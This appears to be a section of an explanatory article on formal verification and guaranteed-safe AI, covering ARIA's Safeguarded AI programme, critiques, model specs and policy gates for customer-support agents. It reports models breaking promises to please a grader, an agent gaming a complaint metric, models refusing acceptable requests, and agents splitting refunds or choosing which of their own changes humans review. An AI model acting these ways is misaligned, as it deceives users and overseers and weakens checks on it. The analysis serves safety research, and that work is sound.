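The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the agent will be safe for n steps if the model is right. The agent will then be safe with a probability of at least

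(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, which a busy support agent could take in a morning. The agent may be much safer than that, but the proof no longer shows it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a range of possible behaviour for each person and requiring the proof to hold across that whole range. This works for the refund rule, which should hold whatever the customer writes, but not for a promise to satisfy every customer, because the range would include customers whom nothing satisfies.

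The specification raises its own problems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking compliance would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

A company could use a simpler measure, such as the number of complaints. But an agent told to reduce complaints might make it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An agent can finish answering every message within an hour, but the goal of making customers happier has no point at which it is complete.

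### Can a proof reach the real world?

Critics object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers of AI are in the physical and social world. For example, engineers can prove that a spacecraft's computer follows its design, but not that the spacecraft will land safely.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Anyone who proves a system safe according to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out what could go wrong and why.

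Much of the dispute concerns machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that such machines should produce only DNA proved safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The proof would have to cover everything the DNA might do in a human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower goal, building a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, checking the machine against it is much closer to comparing two circuits. But the list might not include a dangerous new sequence.

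Another objection is that AI models are too large to verify. Even a small one has a few billion numbers, and Hatfield-Dodds warns against treating them as ordinary real numbers. Computers round their results, so a typical program calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0 instead of 1. A proof that ignores rounding therefore might not hold for the model that runs.

A verifier can check each of a model's outputs, so a guaranteed safe system doesn't necessarily require a proof about the model itself. For example, nobody has to understand how Claude works to check its Rocq proofs. More broadly, Omohundro proposes designing systems so that people can verify them, rather than verifying whatever already exists.

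This answer is convincing for software with an exact specification, but less so for customer support, where much of an agent's value comes from understanding messages that no one anticipated. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People would still have to manage the risks of the remaining AI systems.

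Supporters also point out that physics describes everyday matter extremely well, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that without detailed facts about human cells, even perfect physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic.

The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. But people might not be able to read the AI's model, and the paper accepts that accuracy and readability may conflict when human behaviour is involved. Its better argument is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down.

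### What happened to the programme

ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann has since taken over. The programme's plans have changed considerably.

The original plan included £18 million for training specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

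The programme had also aimed to persuade countries to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs before anyone acted on them. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree to this in time. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Dalrymple still thinks the original idea is technically feasible. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple describes keeping a powerful AI in a secure container and giving it only problems with a single right answer. For example, people might ask for a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. They would add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design could be best. The AI would then have no freedom to hide anything in its answer.

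Dalrymple's rough guess is that tasks people could specify this tightly account for 5 to 12% of GDP, which leaves out most of the economy. Customer support would mostly be left out, because many different replies can be equally good and nobody wants to rank every possible reply.

The world model in this plan would let the AI prove statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", without predicting the future in detail. People would have to check the scientific assumptions behind the proofs, which Dalrymple thinks could take many thousands of scientists. Ammann similarly expects that as proofs become easier, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is developing ways to help people audit them.

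### Could human values go inside the proof?

Adam Chlipala, whose end-to-end proofs appeared in the section on compilers, has suggested a way to avoid putting human values in the top-level specification. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* compares specifying an AI's goals to making a wish to a genie, who may grant it literally.

Chlipala worries that a specification of human values would be too complicated to trust. Its parts could also interact, so someone might have to consider every pair. A specification with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100.

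The lightbulb's theorem didn't have to include the rules of its programming language, because those rules were only a step in the proof. Similarly, a theorem about an AI system might state a simpler goal, and the system could develop its own model of people to reach it. If a mistake in that model prevented the system from reaching the goal, the proof would fail.

But this protects people only if the simpler goal covers everything they care about. Suppose a company's top-level goal is to keep 95% of its customers for a year. The proof would include the agent's model of what customers want, so a mistake that drove too many customers away would make the proof fail. But if customers had no other supplier, the agent could treat them badly and the proof would still succeed, because they would stay anyway.

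Programming languages are also easier to include in a proof because people designed them and can write down their rules. No one has comparable rules for people. Chlipala also notes that existing end-to-end proofs assume perfect knowledge of the layer below, while AI agents face uncertainty and sometimes systems that try to mislead them.

### What AI companies write down instead

AI companies write long documents, often called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. These contain both broad principles and detailed rules. They are written in natural language, so they don't determine a model's correct behaviour the way RTL determines a circuit's.

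Model specs are also used to train the model, whereas RTL only specifies what a synthesis tool should build. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) explains that companies use these specs to decide which answers to reward during training. If a passage is unclear, the model may receive inconsistent rewards and learn its own way of resolving the conflict.

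To find such passages, the study created situations in which two values conflict, using a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. In customer support, for example, a woman might ask for the balance of her late father's account. Helping her would be kind, but asking for proof that she is entitled to know would protect privacy. If a document recommends both values without ranking them, the model has to choose.

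*Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises tests that exposed contradictions and ambiguous passages in specifications, as well as a tendency for models to refuse acceptable requests. Models often behaved differently from one another even when trained with the same specification, and strong disagreement between models was a good indicator of a problem in the specification.

Such a disagreement is useful because, like a checker's counterexample, it gives the company a specific case to decide. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models with similar training data may share a misreading, like the two chip engineers.

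### When the translator aims at the check

Synthesis tools also optimise, but through steps that should leave the circuit's function unchanged. If a tool has a bug, the resulting mistake is not especially likely to be one that the equivalence checker misses.

When an AI model is trained by reward, by contrast, it tries things, an automatic grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

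In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

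| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. If they had described only the grader's preference, a model might have assumed that users shared it and followed it for the users' sake. The researchers also tried a similar method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

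The honesty of the later version of o3 clearly depended on what it believed the grader wanted, and a similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The effect varied between tasks. These results also don't show how often a released model would break a promise, because the versions of o3 tested had received no safety training and o3 is now an old model.

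This matters most when a check is incomplete. A synthesis tool's mistakes may fall in a gap in the tests by chance, but a model that pursues the grader's approval has a reason to use it. More tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will pass those too.

An exact proof is much less vulnerable because it has to cover every case and is valid regardless of why the model wrote it. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple said that a small, trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to exploit than a set of test cases. But the model can still exploit a weak specification, and "run our customer support well" is very weak.

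### Limits that can be exact

A company can forbid particular actions without fully defining good customer support. Several of the systems tested on τ²-bench let the agent write freely to the customer but require a separate check to approve any command that changes a database record. *NOMOS* turns a written policy into such checks and verifies them before the agent runs. *PolicyGuard* uses another AI model as the check, which can take the conversation into account but may misjudge it.

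A gate for refunds might require all of these conditions:

```
refund_target == order.payment_source
amount <= order.price
amount <= 200 or manager_approved
```

A program can enforce these rules without modelling the customer, because they apply whatever the customer says. But they contain a mistake. If an order cost £120, the agent could refund £120 twice, and each refund would pass. The rule should limit the total:

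```
already_refunded + amount <= order.price
```

The approval rule has the same weakness, since an agent could split a £300 refund into two of £150. Exact rules are short enough for people to find such gaps, but someone still has to check for them. The gate also depends on accurate records. If the agent can edit the payment source because a customer claims to have a new card, the first condition offers little protection.

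Permissions are simpler. An agent without permission to change payment details can't change them by mistake, however persuasive the customer is. But it also can't help a customer whose card really has changed, so that request has to go to a person or a separate system.

Prohibitions don't make an agent useful either. An agent that refused every request would never break a rule against changing bookings, but it would fail all 26 airline tasks that require action. The company still has to rely on tests, complaints and people's judgement to find out whether customers are getting the help they should.

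Human approval can cover actions that have no exact rule, such as closing an account after a dispute, but it works only if people have time to examine each case. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 changes a day and each takes a person a minute to review. Reviewing them all would take 83 hours, while reviewing the most consequential 2% would take an hour and 40 minutes. The company then has to decide which changes are consequential. If the agent makes this choice, it could leave out the changes that most need review.
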